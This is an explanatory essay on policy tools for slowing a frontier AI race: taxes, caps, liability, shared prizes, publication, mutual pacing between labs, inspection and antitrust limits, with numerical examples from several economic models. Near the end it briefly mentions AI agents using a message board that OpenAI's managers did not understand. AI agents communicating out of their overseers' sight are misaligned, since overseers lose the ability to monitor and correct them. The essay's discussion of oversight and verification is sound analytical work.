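A government can change what speed costs a lab or what it earns, instead of capping speed. A tax makes effort more expensive, liability makes a lab pay for the harm it causes, and prize sharing narrows the gap between what first and second place earn. A tax can slow either kind of race, while liability mostly addresses danger and prize sharing rivalry.

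### A tax in the two games

In the pasture example, each of three herdsmen keeps three animals and earns 9. With a tax of 4 per animal, each keeps two, which is the best number for the group. The total harvest rises from 27 to 36, but 24 goes in tax, so each herdsman is left with 4 instead of 9. They gain only if the government gives the money back.

In the contest for a prize of 12, each of three rivals spends 2.67 and nets 1.33. Suppose the government taxes effort at 100%, so a unit costs 2 instead of 1. Each rival halves its effort to 1.33 and pays another 1.33 in tax. Its chance of winning is still one in three, so it still nets 1.33. The government collects 4, which the rivals used to waste trying to outdo one another.

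| | Commons | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort without a tax | 9 | 8 |
| Total effort with the tax | 6 | 4 |
| Payoff to each player without a tax | 9 | 1.33 |
| With the tax, if the government keeps the revenue | 4 | 1.33 |
| With the tax, if it returns the revenue equally | 12 | 2.67 |
| One player escapes the tax: the escaper | 25 | 4.32 |
| One escapes: each of the others, before any refund | 1 | 0.48 |

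The refunds have to be fixed sums. A lab that expected to get back a third of whatever it paid would treat the tax as a third lower.

In the earlier mixed race, where speed also raises the risk of catastrophe, a tax of 1.5 per unit halves both the labs' speed and that risk. Each lab still nets 1.33.

A tax that misses one player hurts the others more than a cap that misses one player does. Under the cap in the earlier example, the two herdsmen who obeyed got 8 each, and the two contestants who obeyed got 1.50 each. Under the tax, the herdsmen get 1 each and the contestants 0.48, because they keep cutting back as the untaxed player expands. A tax on American labs alone would have this problem if Chinese labs were close behind.

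### Frank's tax on positional spending

The contest example shows why Frank wants to tax positional spending. If a tax leads every family to build a somewhat smaller house, nobody's house looks worse beside the neighbours', and the government has money for something else. *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), an outline of Frank's argument, compares such remedies to an arms control agreement. Frank himself compares them to pollution charges, and says that a government can adopt them without endorsing envy, just as it can charge for pollution without endorsing pollution.

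Critics reply that nobody can separate positional spending from useful spending. Econlib (2011) addresses Frank's statement that school quality is inherently relative. If quality were only relative, a government could halve school funding without making any student worse off. Likewise, an AI experiment that helps a lab overtake its rival may also produce a model that is better at finding tumours.

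In *Assume the Positional*, Kashdan and Klein (2006) accept that positional goods are scarce but argue that various mechanisms already reduce the waste. They think Frank's case depends on doubtful assumptions, including that winner-take-all markets are widespread. The blog post *Frank Folds* accepts the basic idea but raises the concern that people will apply it only to spending they already dislike.

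Frank avoids the sorting problem with a broad consumption tax that has higher rates for people who spend more, so the government doesn't have to decide which goods are positional. But a broad tax on computing would fall on hospitals and safety researchers as well as on the labs in the race. In *Robert Frank's Reply to My Reply to*, part of an exchange with David Friedman, Frank agrees that health and safety are among the least positional things people want. By that reasoning, a tax on AI should exempt safety research, but then officials would again have to sort, this time deciding which research counts as safety research.

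The other objection is that outsiders may benefit from a race that is wasteful for the racers. Cato Unbound's *Nye on Positional Goods and the Paradox of Growth* (2009) defends status-seeking because it drives the effort that raises living standards. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 1.5 to customers beyond what they pay. The tax that cuts effort from 8 to 4 then saves the rivals 4 in costs but deprives customers of 6.

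This is a good objection to taxing every contest, but it doesn't rule out a tax on a dangerous one. The right tax depends on all the harms and benefits, including the rivals' wasted spending, the danger and the gain to customers. If that gain is large enough, the government should subsidise the race instead.

### When a tax helps even without a refund

The herdsmen lose from a tax unless they get the money back, and the contestants break even. Kotchen and Salant found that raising costs can also make every user of a commons better off, even if the government throws the revenue away. In one of their fishery examples with five users, the best tax raises each user's profit from 0.17 to 0.20. The tax leads users to fish less, as an agreement among them would, and the recovery of the fish adds more to their profits than the tax takes.

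This happens only if the total harvest falls as effort rises, but at a decreasing rate. On the pasture it falls at an increasing rate, so the herdsmen lose. Kotchen and Salant credit that older result to Dasgupta and Heal. A contest with a fixed prize is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so each rival nets 1.33 with or without the tax.

AI labs could be in the favourable case. Suppose each unit of speed in the mixed race adds 1/12 to the total hazard, so that each extra unit reduces the chance of survival by less than the one before. Without a tax, the chance of catastrophe is 31 per cent and each lab nets 1.26. A tax of 1 per unit lowers that chance to 21 per cent and raises each lab's net payoff to 1.30, even with no refund. The gain is small, but labs that believed in a danger like this would have little reason to oppose a tax that all of them paid.

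Kotchen and Salant show that if people can freely enter the commons, a cost increase that raises existing users' profits also attracts newcomers, which may cancel the gain. In frontier AI, new labs could also add to the danger.

### Why uncertainty favours a limit

A government that knew everything could reach the same speed with a tax or a cap. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked which is better when a regulator doesn't know what restraint will cost the people it regulates. The government can then use a tax to set the price of speed without knowing what speed will result, or use a cap to set the speed without knowing the cost.

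Suppose a regulator expects labs to gain 10 − X from one more unit of speed, where X is their total speed, but the true gain is equally likely to be 12 − X or 8 − X. If each unit does 5 of damage however fast the labs are going, a tax of 5 per unit leads them to the best total speed in either case, which is 7 in the first and 3 in the second. A cap of 5, the best total under the regulator's estimate, is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

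Now suppose the damage from one more unit of speed is 5 when total speed is 5, and rises by 4 with each further unit. The best speed is 5.4 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. The tax still produces a speed of 7 in the first case and 3 in the second, while the cap of 5 is nearly right in both. In this example, the tax's error causes 16 times as much loss as the cap's.

Weitzman's rule is that limits are better than prices if and only if benefits curve more than costs. For AI, a cap is better than a tax if the damage from extra speed climbs faster than the labs' gain from it falls. One of Weitzman's examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for flights could bring disastrously few planes or far too many. He wrote that it isn't worthwhile to "fool around" with prices in emergencies.

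A threshold would make AI resemble the rescue. If safety research can keep up at one speed but not at a slightly higher one, a small error in the tax could be fatal. If each increase in speed instead adds the same amount of danger, the case for a cap is weaker, however many people a catastrophe would kill. But if each increase adds even slightly more danger than the last, the size of the potential loss magnifies that difference relative to the labs' profits, which strengthens the case for a cap.

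Two of Weitzman's other results also favour a cap. Taxes do better when there are many independent producers, because the producers for whom cutting back is most costly then cut back least. But there are only a few frontier labs, and they use similar technology. A cap also gains an advantage if restraint costs most when it is most valuable, because a fixed tax would restrain labs least at those times. That could easily happen late in the takeoff period, when a lead is worth the most and the models are most dangerous.

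Gan's equations give an idea of how hard the tax would be to set. To slow three racing labs to the pace they would keep under a common rule, the tax would have to take about 2.7 per cent of a lab's expected payoff for each month sooner the lab arrived. If Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion measured that payoff, the charge would be $40 billion a month, more than twice the company's revenue for the whole third quarter. If contest sensitivity were half of Gan's guess, the right charge would be $21 billion a month, and if it were double, $78 billion. The government could control the labs' speed with a cap on research without knowing this number.

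Countries may still choose the wrong tool. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the rule to several governments acting strategically. If their uncertainties are independent, each chooses between a tax and a limit based on its own benefits and costs. If a government ignores harm abroad, its damage curve is flatter than the world's, so it might pick a tax when a limit would be better for the world.

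### Compute prices and subsidies

A tax on all compute would also raise the price of safety research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but can make its system harder to keep safe.

When the developers are identical, dearer compute makes disaster less likely only if

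θ > α / β

where α is how strongly safety responds to compute spent on it, β is the same for performance, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a higher price makes each developer halve its compute for both purposes. If θ is 2, the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster rise by 41 per cent. If θ is 0.5, they fall by 16 per cent. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so a tax on compute in general is a gamble. A tax on compute for capabilities research alone would avoid raising the price of safety.

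Jensen and colleagues also looked at subsidies to one developer. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without losing its lead. A small subsidy can do harm by bringing the developers closer together in the race or by pushing the one without a subsidy to cut corners.

They also considered two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and a subsidy that halves one developer's compute price. If performance and safety conflict moderately, the subsidy should go to the more productive developer. If they conflict strongly, it is best to subsidise neither.

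Giving the money to the more cautious developer is not reliably better either. It helps if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy. When their beliefs differ less, it often makes things worse. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many combinations of numbers, but did not prove them. The model also assumes that a developer benefits from better performance only through a higher chance of winning, whereas a real company with an unbeatable lead might keep racing for the revenue.

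### Liability and bankruptcy

Coase's factory would have a reason to make less noise if it had to pay the doctor for lost income. Similarly, a lab that must compensate the people it harms will consider harm it would otherwise ignore. Liability therefore addresses the commons part of the race, but not the positional contest. A job candidate can't sue a rival for wearing a nicer suit, and a lab can't sue a competitor for winning its customers with a better model.

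Perfect liability among the labs would therefore not end the contest. It corresponds to Gan's case without the hazard externality, in which the chance of catastrophe is still 33 per cent.

Bankruptcy makes real liability much weaker than that. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion can release a model that has a 90 per cent chance of earning $200 billion and a 10 per cent chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. If the lab had to pay for all the damage, releasing the model would lose it $320 billion on average, so it would hold the model back. But the lab can't lose more than the $1 trillion it has, so releasing the model is worth $80 billion on average to its owners.

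In the catastrophe Gan models, every lab loses everything, so a court would have nothing left to take. By Gan's equations, liability alone would slow the labs to the common rule's pace only if each expected to lose about 33 times its own stake. Liability is more useful for accidents that a company can survive, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared catastrophe may not deter racers at all, however terrible it is. In the model, two players can each deploy AGI. It is worth V if it works safely, which has probability π. Otherwise, both players lose D. The first to deploy pays a cost I, and the other gets a share S of the value. Their payoffs are

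leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following.

For example, suppose V is 50, π is 80 per cent, D is 200 and I is 8, and the follower gets no share of the prize. Leading is worth 40 − 40 − 8 = −8, and following is worth −40. A player deploys despite expecting a loss, because following is worse. If D doubles to 400, leading is worth −48 and following −80, so leading is still better by 32. Tan calls the range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With D at 200, it runs from V = 10, where leading starts to beat following, to V = 60, where the leader breaks even. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger, because it raises the value at which the leader breaks even.

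This gets worse if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent, going first seems to save it another 0.1 × 200 = 20. In the example, it would then deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. Such a player becomes more eager to go first the more it fears catastrophe.

The cancellation depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that if the player holds back, the rival deploys now with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would hold back too, the choice at V = 50 is between −8 and 0, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues, in whose model countries can settle on restraint if the danger is great enough, because Tan starts with a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. An article from the Lowy Institute applies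 the argument to Washington and Beijing, and describes each as fearing the other's success more than the technology. That may be accurate, but it doesn't show that either would deploy a system it expected to be ruinous.

A penalty that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that if the leader has to pay 2D when its system fails, it will deploy only when the two players together expect to gain. In the example, this penalty is 400 and raises the threshold for deploying from 10 to 110. A penalty of 100 raises it to 35.

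Since nobody can collect after a global catastrophe, Tan wants developers to put up the money beforehand, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. The penalty in Tan's equations applies only if the system fails, which has a one in five chance. A deposit of 80 that was certain to be forfeited for uncertified deployment would therefore deter as much as the 400 penalty. But the deposit would be useless if the inspector certified unsafe systems.

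Tan concedes that no company or government could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still help, and they could cover survivable disasters in full. A player that expected AGI to bring total dominance might simply give up the deposit.

### Sharing the prize

If the loser received part of the prize, coming second would be less frightening. In Tan's example, the follower would have to receive about 45 per cent of the value of AGI for the threshold for deploying to rise to 110. With an equal split, neither player would have a reason to go first.

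The contest example shows what smaller transfers could do. If the winner of the prize of 12 must put half of it into a pool that all three rivals share equally, each is sure of 2 and competes for the remaining 6. Total effort falls from 8 to 4, and each nets 2.67 instead of 1.33, the same result as a tax with a refund. If the pooled 6 went to the public instead, effort would also fall to 4, but each rival would net only 0.67. Labs would therefore prefer to share with one another, while the public might prefer to receive the money.

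An ordinary profits tax would not slow this contest. If the government takes half of a lab's winnings but lets the lab deduct its costs, every choice is worth half as much as before, so the same speed is still best. To slow the labs, the tax has to fall on the winnings without a full deduction for the cost of racing.

Gan's model suggests that sharing the prize could have a large effect. If the prize for leadership fell from half to a quarter of the three labs' total potential gains, and contest sensitivity stayed the same, racing labs would cut their research from 50 to 8 per cent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. One way to reduce the prize to a quarter would be for the winner to put half of it into a pool shared equally. If the prize were three quarters of the total, labs would race as fast as they could, and the chance of catastrophe would be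 81 per cent.

Sharing also helps in a commons. If the three herdsmen pooled half of the harvest and divided it equally, they would keep eight animals between them instead of nine, and each would get 10.67 instead of 9. Animals cost nothing to keep in that example. When effort is costly, too much sharing leads people to leave the work to others, as the companies in Doraszelski's model do when the loser can copy a discovery for free. A guaranteed payment for losers could also encourage more labs to enter the race. A winner with decisive power, particularly a state, might refuse to pay.

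### Publishing every discovery

Labs could also share their knowledge. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. All the labs then work from the same frontier and reach the end of the takeoff period together.

Sharing a frontier removes the contest, because a discovery that reaches everyone at once gives nobody a lead. It also removes the hazard externality. When labs work separately, one that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but bears only a third of the danger it adds. When they share a frontier, its extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third as much. The lab's benefit then shrinks to match its share of the danger, so it weighs the two as a common rule would. In Gan's model, labs then slow down to the common rule's pace without anyone ordering them to.

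That result depends on complete and immediate publication. If a lab could keep its findings private for three months, its chance of winning against two level rivals would rise from 33 to 39 per cent by Gan's formula. Three months is about the lag of the best open-weight model in December 2026. Releasing a finished model's weights is also less than Gan requires, since the lab needn't reveal how it trained the model or what it has found since.

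Labs would be tempted to keep secrets for the same reason. A lab that withheld one important discovery could still use everything its rivals published, which would put it ahead of them all. Its secret would be more useful if the other labs were honest. Inspectors would also find it much harder to prove that a researcher had withheld knowledge than to count a lab's chips.

Gan also treats three labs' shared research as the average of their contributions, so pooling it doesn't speed anything up. If their contributions added up instead, and they kept spending half of their compute on research, the takeoff period would last about 12.5 months instead of 18. They would have to slow down considerably to get back to 18 months.

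Gan's model doesn't account for foreign rivals reading the findings too. If American labs published everything, they would end the contest among themselves but help Chinese labs catch up, so a government that cares about rank would probably forbid it. The model also covers only the danger of labs losing control of their own systems. Publication could help criminals or terrorists build dangerous systems, and these groups would have no share in the prize and perhaps no interest in avoiding a catastrophe.

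## When can rivals hold each other to a slower pace?

Caps, taxes and liability all need a government to enforce them. Until one acts, a lab that wants a slower race can either slow down alone and hope its rivals follow, or slow down on the understanding that everyone will speed up again if anyone cheats. Slowing down alone achieves little in Gan's model. Mutual restraint can hold without a government, but only if the danger is great enough and rivals find out about cheating in time.

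### One lab slows down alone

In Gan's model, if one of the three racing labs cuts research from 50 to 0.06 per cent of its compute, the level the common rule sets for all three, the other two cut theirs only to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Gan calculates that this is 27 per cent of the reduction from binding all three labs to the rule. A milder cut by one lab achieves a similar fraction of the smaller reduction from binding all three to that milder level.

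| Cautious lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the cautious lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down a little because the cautious lab has almost dropped out of the contest. Each rival's chance of winning rises from a third to about a half, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. By Gan's formulas, it now requires a safety benefit of about 7.5 per cent to delay another month, down from 8.3 per cent. If the prize were smaller than Gan assumes, rivals would react to one lab's slight slowdown by speeding up.

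The cautious lab makes the others safer at a loss to itself. It arrives about four years after them and has roughly a 1 per cent chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after counting the lower risk of catastrophe, while each rival's expected payoff more than doubles.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about how rivals would respond. According to a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy, where two of the three economists work, if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. One reason for the difference is that the resources a firm takes away from speed go into safety in their model, whereas in Gan's they go to customers because each lab's safety spending is fixed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that commitment devices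 help "in some environments".

Rivals can hold each other to a slower pace only if they can rely on each other's commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. A company that can withdraw a pledge when competition gets tougher gives its rivals little reason to slow down.

### When pacing enforces itself

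In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking labs would keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. In their model, each lab can change its speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research that neither lab controls steadily raises the safety threshold, the highest level of capability that is safe to build. A lab at full speed advances faster than the threshold rises.

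There is no danger while the more capable lab stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both labs' profits for good. Only the leader's capability affects the danger, so a second lab just behind it adds none.

A lab's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Because α is larger than β, both labs earn more if they advance together.

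As an invented example, suppose a year at full speed raises a lab's profit by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent. The threshold rises half as fast as a lab moving at full speed, and the labs discount future profits at 15 per cent a year. If both race, each lab's profit grows by about 10 per cent a year until disaster strikes. If both stay exactly at the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by about 5 per cent a year and no disaster happens. The table shows what each course is worth to a lab, in years of its current profit, when both labs start at the threshold.

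| Danger above the threshold (% a year) | Both race | Both pace | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5 | 10 | Only racing |
| 7 | 8.3 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 12 | 5.9 | 10 | Only pacing |

When the danger is 3 per cent, either lab can secure at least 12.5 by racing, whatever the other does, so permanent pacing can't last. At 7 per cent, both labs prefer pacing but can still get stuck racing, because neither wants to lose ground to a rival that never slows down. At 12 per cent, a lab in the lead would slow down for a while even if it knew its rival would always race. Until the rival catches up, the leader alone decides how far the frontier is above the threshold. By slowing down, it avoids a 12 per cent danger and gives up only 10 percentage points of growth.

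If g is the threshold's speed as a fraction of full speed, the boundaries between these cases are

(1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α

which are 5 and 10 per cent a year in the example. The distance between them is (1 − g) × β, so the range in which labs want to pace but may race anyway exists only because each lab's progress hurts the other. In this model, then, rivalry creates the trap and a large enough danger gets the labs out of it. The shared hazard would probably do more to cause racing if the two labs' dangers added up, as they do in Gan's model.

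Under pacing, the lab that is behind races until it draws level, while the leader waits, sometimes after racing a little further. From then on, both keep to the threshold. If the danger never exceeds the upper boundary, a simple threat can also sustain pacing. Both labs pace until one departs from the agreed speed, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this works exactly when both labs prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing.

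Whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, a lab at the threshold has a small lead. If the follower will keep to the slower pace once it has caught up, the leader slows down. If the follower will race forever, the leader races too, because slowing down until the follower catches up would earn the leader 1.5 per cent less than racing at once.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because labs that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. If the threshold rose at 80 per cent of full speed instead of half, the boundaries in my invented example would drop to 2 and 4 per cent, and labs facing a danger of 3 per cent could sustain pacing.

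Labs also have to start before safety falls too far behind. With a danger of 7 per cent a year, two level labs above the threshold would stop for up to about 20 months to let safety catch up. If it would take longer, they would rather race forever.

Unlike real labs, the two labs in the model share a correct estimate of the danger and can see the threshold. If one real lab puts the danger at 3 per cent and the other at 7, the first will race, and the second's willingness to slow down won't help. The model also leaves out any third lab that could enter while the first two wait.

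### What rivals need to see

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as *Racing to Ruin* reports.

Secrecy is one reason rivals may fail to hold each other to a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that rivals see a lab's progress only when it releases a model, after a fixed lag. A lab can then race in secret during the lag and keep its lead, even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. In the invented example, a lab that cheated for a year would gain a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress.

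Pacing can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. With the numbers above, a danger above the upper boundary, at 10 per cent a year, would sustain pacing whatever the lag. At 7 per cent the lag must be under 4.7 years, at 5.5 per cent under about a year, and at 5.1 per cent under about ten weeks. Labs that barely prefer pacing to racing would therefore need to learn about one another's internal models almost immediately. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside the labs and track research before release.

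*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, considers labs that cannot restart once they stop. If labs are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a lab that stops alone gives up too much before its rival can follow, so both may race until disaster comes. If they learn quickly enough, both always stop eventually, but each prefers to stop second.

Trust also matters, because each lab may suspect that its rival would never stop. If that suspicion is strong, the labs race to disaster even if both were willing to stop. With moderate trust, faster news about the rival can at first make things worse, because a lab then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and neither wants to go first. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when news arrives even faster.

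In an earlier model of races between states, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also find that transparency about rivals' capabilities can lower the risk or raise it (*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, 2023). States have less reason to cut corners on safety if they discover they are far apart, but may compete harder if they discover they are close. High contest sensitivity usually makes races more dangerous in this model, as it does in Gan's.

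These results concern different kinds of information. Rivals need to know whether anyone has exceeded the agreed pace, but knowing who is ahead and by how much can make a close race closer. An evaluator could report only whether each lab was complying, which would preserve much of the benefit of monitoring, though rivals would have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

### Races in the laboratory

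In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. A safe player earned 1 point if the other was also safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe player earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one.

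The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players never knew which round would be the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

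The table shows what different strategies earn on average in a race of nine rounds.

| Strategy | 10% highest risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe, against a safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, against a safe rival | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe, against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe, against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

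The level of risk made less difference than Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. People played unsafe about as often when the highest risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90. This may be partly because a single unsafe move is enough to beat a safe rival and adds little risk, even in the most dangerous version of the game. People's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their moves either.

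A rival's last move predicted what a player did next. When two players were level and one had just played safe, its odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if its rival had just played unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among pairs who had both just played safe, being a step further ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe move, but this result was barely significant and depended on accounting for the player's first move. For players who had just played unsafe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

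A setback in this game hurts only the winner, so a rival's unsafe moves can make a player lose without putting that player at risk of a setback. The experiment suggests that people copy a rival's recklessness even when they alone bear the risk of doing so, which fits a positional race better than a commons problem. The same habit could help with pacing, because people who match unsafe moves may match safe ones too. But the game can't show how players would behave if one company's accident ruined everyone.

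In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven AI language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, people had played unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafe 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. A rival's last move best predicted what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the players, and two of the Gemini models responded most to the level of risk.

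The pattern was no clearer in races with three to five players, where adding players did not steadily raise or lower the rate of unsafe moves. GPT-5-nano made an unsafe move in 20 per cent of rounds when leading and 33 per cent when last. When its instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it did so more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent).

Some models may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. An AI model's choices in such a game are therefore poor evidence of how companies would behave, and the human results are a better guide despite their limits.

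### What the labs did in 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the attack on Hugging Face in July had forced his company to stop its own model training for a time, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare. One lab's brief stop after a security breach is far less than an agreement between rivals, but it shows that a lab will sometimes accept a delay when the danger is immediate and involves it directly.

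In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's. They would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The other two steps are the limits for labs in democratic countries and the global agreement discussed earlier.

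Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Their replies suggest that the leading labs might be in the middle range of the model, where each would slow down if it expected the others to. But a lab that intended to keep racing could easily say the same, since it would also like its rivals to slow down.

Anthropic's commitment to the first step would let rivals learn of its progress sooner, provided that the evaluators could tell them. It wouldn't let Anthropic see what OpenAI or Google is doing, and mutual pacing requires each side to see the other's progress. The step is still useful as an offer that others can match, and Anthropic would give up much less by taking it than by slowing down.

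On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised four layers of protection: controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

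Gan therefore expects the race to continue as fast as before. The audits could still lower the risk by leading labs to do more safety research. If every lab doubled its safety share to 10 per cent of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 per cent. Even the fivefold increase described earlier leaves it at about 54 per cent, because labs respond by racing harder. Labs also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. A 25 per cent improvement would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 63 per cent if labs kept their old speed, but only to 66 per cent once they speed up.

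These figures assume that the audits greatly change what labs spend on safety, but the accord doesn't require labs to change their spending. Gan's model also doesn't measure how well auditors would catch particular mistakes, so the accord could prevent some accidents that the model leaves out. But the signatories don't have to publish their audit results, so the accord in its present form does little to help rivals find out whether one of them has sped up.

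Anthropic's 14-day wait and postponed training run were small compared with the acceleration that METR found at the company in November. That acceleration is better evidence to rivals of what Anthropic will do than its chief executive's essays.

### Incumbents and antitrust law

Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect market leaders. The worry is reasonable, because a rule that slowed every lab by the same amount would preserve the leaders' advantage for longer, and audits would be hardest for small companies to afford.

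But labs could gain from a common rule even if it didn't protect them from newcomers. With Gan's figures, a common rule more than triples the expected payoff of each of the three labs, almost entirely because it makes a catastrophe much less likely. Similarly, the Harris School of Public Policy article argues that firms may call for regulation out of self-interest, since shared limits relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A lab's support for limits therefore reveals little about its motives, but the details of the rule it asks for are more informative.

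In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits while the follower catches up. The leader loses its lead, which is partly why the follower accepts the slower pace. Amodei's plan is meant to avoid that loss. The critics' case is stronger against a plan that freezes the order of the labs than against one that binds only labs at the frontier and lets others catch up. But letting others catch up has a drawback in Gan's model, where more labs at the frontier mean more racing.

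Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back a better product can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the accord, which doesn't cover speed, could raise antitrust concerns because the companies promised to meet regularly and set standards.

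American law leaves some room for such agreements. Under Justice Department guidance, officials judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", which means they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition instead of treating the arrangement as automatically illegal. Gan would distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. That distinction is helpful but incomplete, because customers lose something when they wait longer for a better AI model. They may gain from having more compute available to serve them in the meantime, but Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't be used to determine whether that gain outweighs the loss.

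Labs could slow down when they see others slowing down, without making an agreement, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. American antitrust law is generally harder to apply to parallel conduct than to an agreement. But for this to work, the labs would need to share information about their internal models, and regulators are often suspicious of such exchanges between competitors. A government that wanted pacing could remove the legal doubt by setting the limit itself or collecting the information on the labs' behalf.

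### What inspectors would have to detect

Inspectors who count chips and check how they are used could catch a lab that trained on undeclared computers, mislabelled its research or kept a stronger model for its own use. They would have more trouble detecting a better training method that needs no extra chips, since it might exist only in a few researchers' notes. They could also miss what a lab's own managers don't understand, as when OpenAI's managers didn't understand the agents' message board.

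Detection also has to come early enough for rivals to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that pause frontier AI while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind the leader, and would need 12 months to catch up if it kept going while the leader halted. Catching up would take longer than the original lag because about four fifths of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of those remain as the gap closes.

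Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that started cheating later could catch up faster, even though the capability gap hadn't changed. After 24 months of pause, it would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries.

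In Gan's example, the pause can last 18.9 months, until the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. If both countries also do matching, verified safety research, the pause can last 25.5 months.

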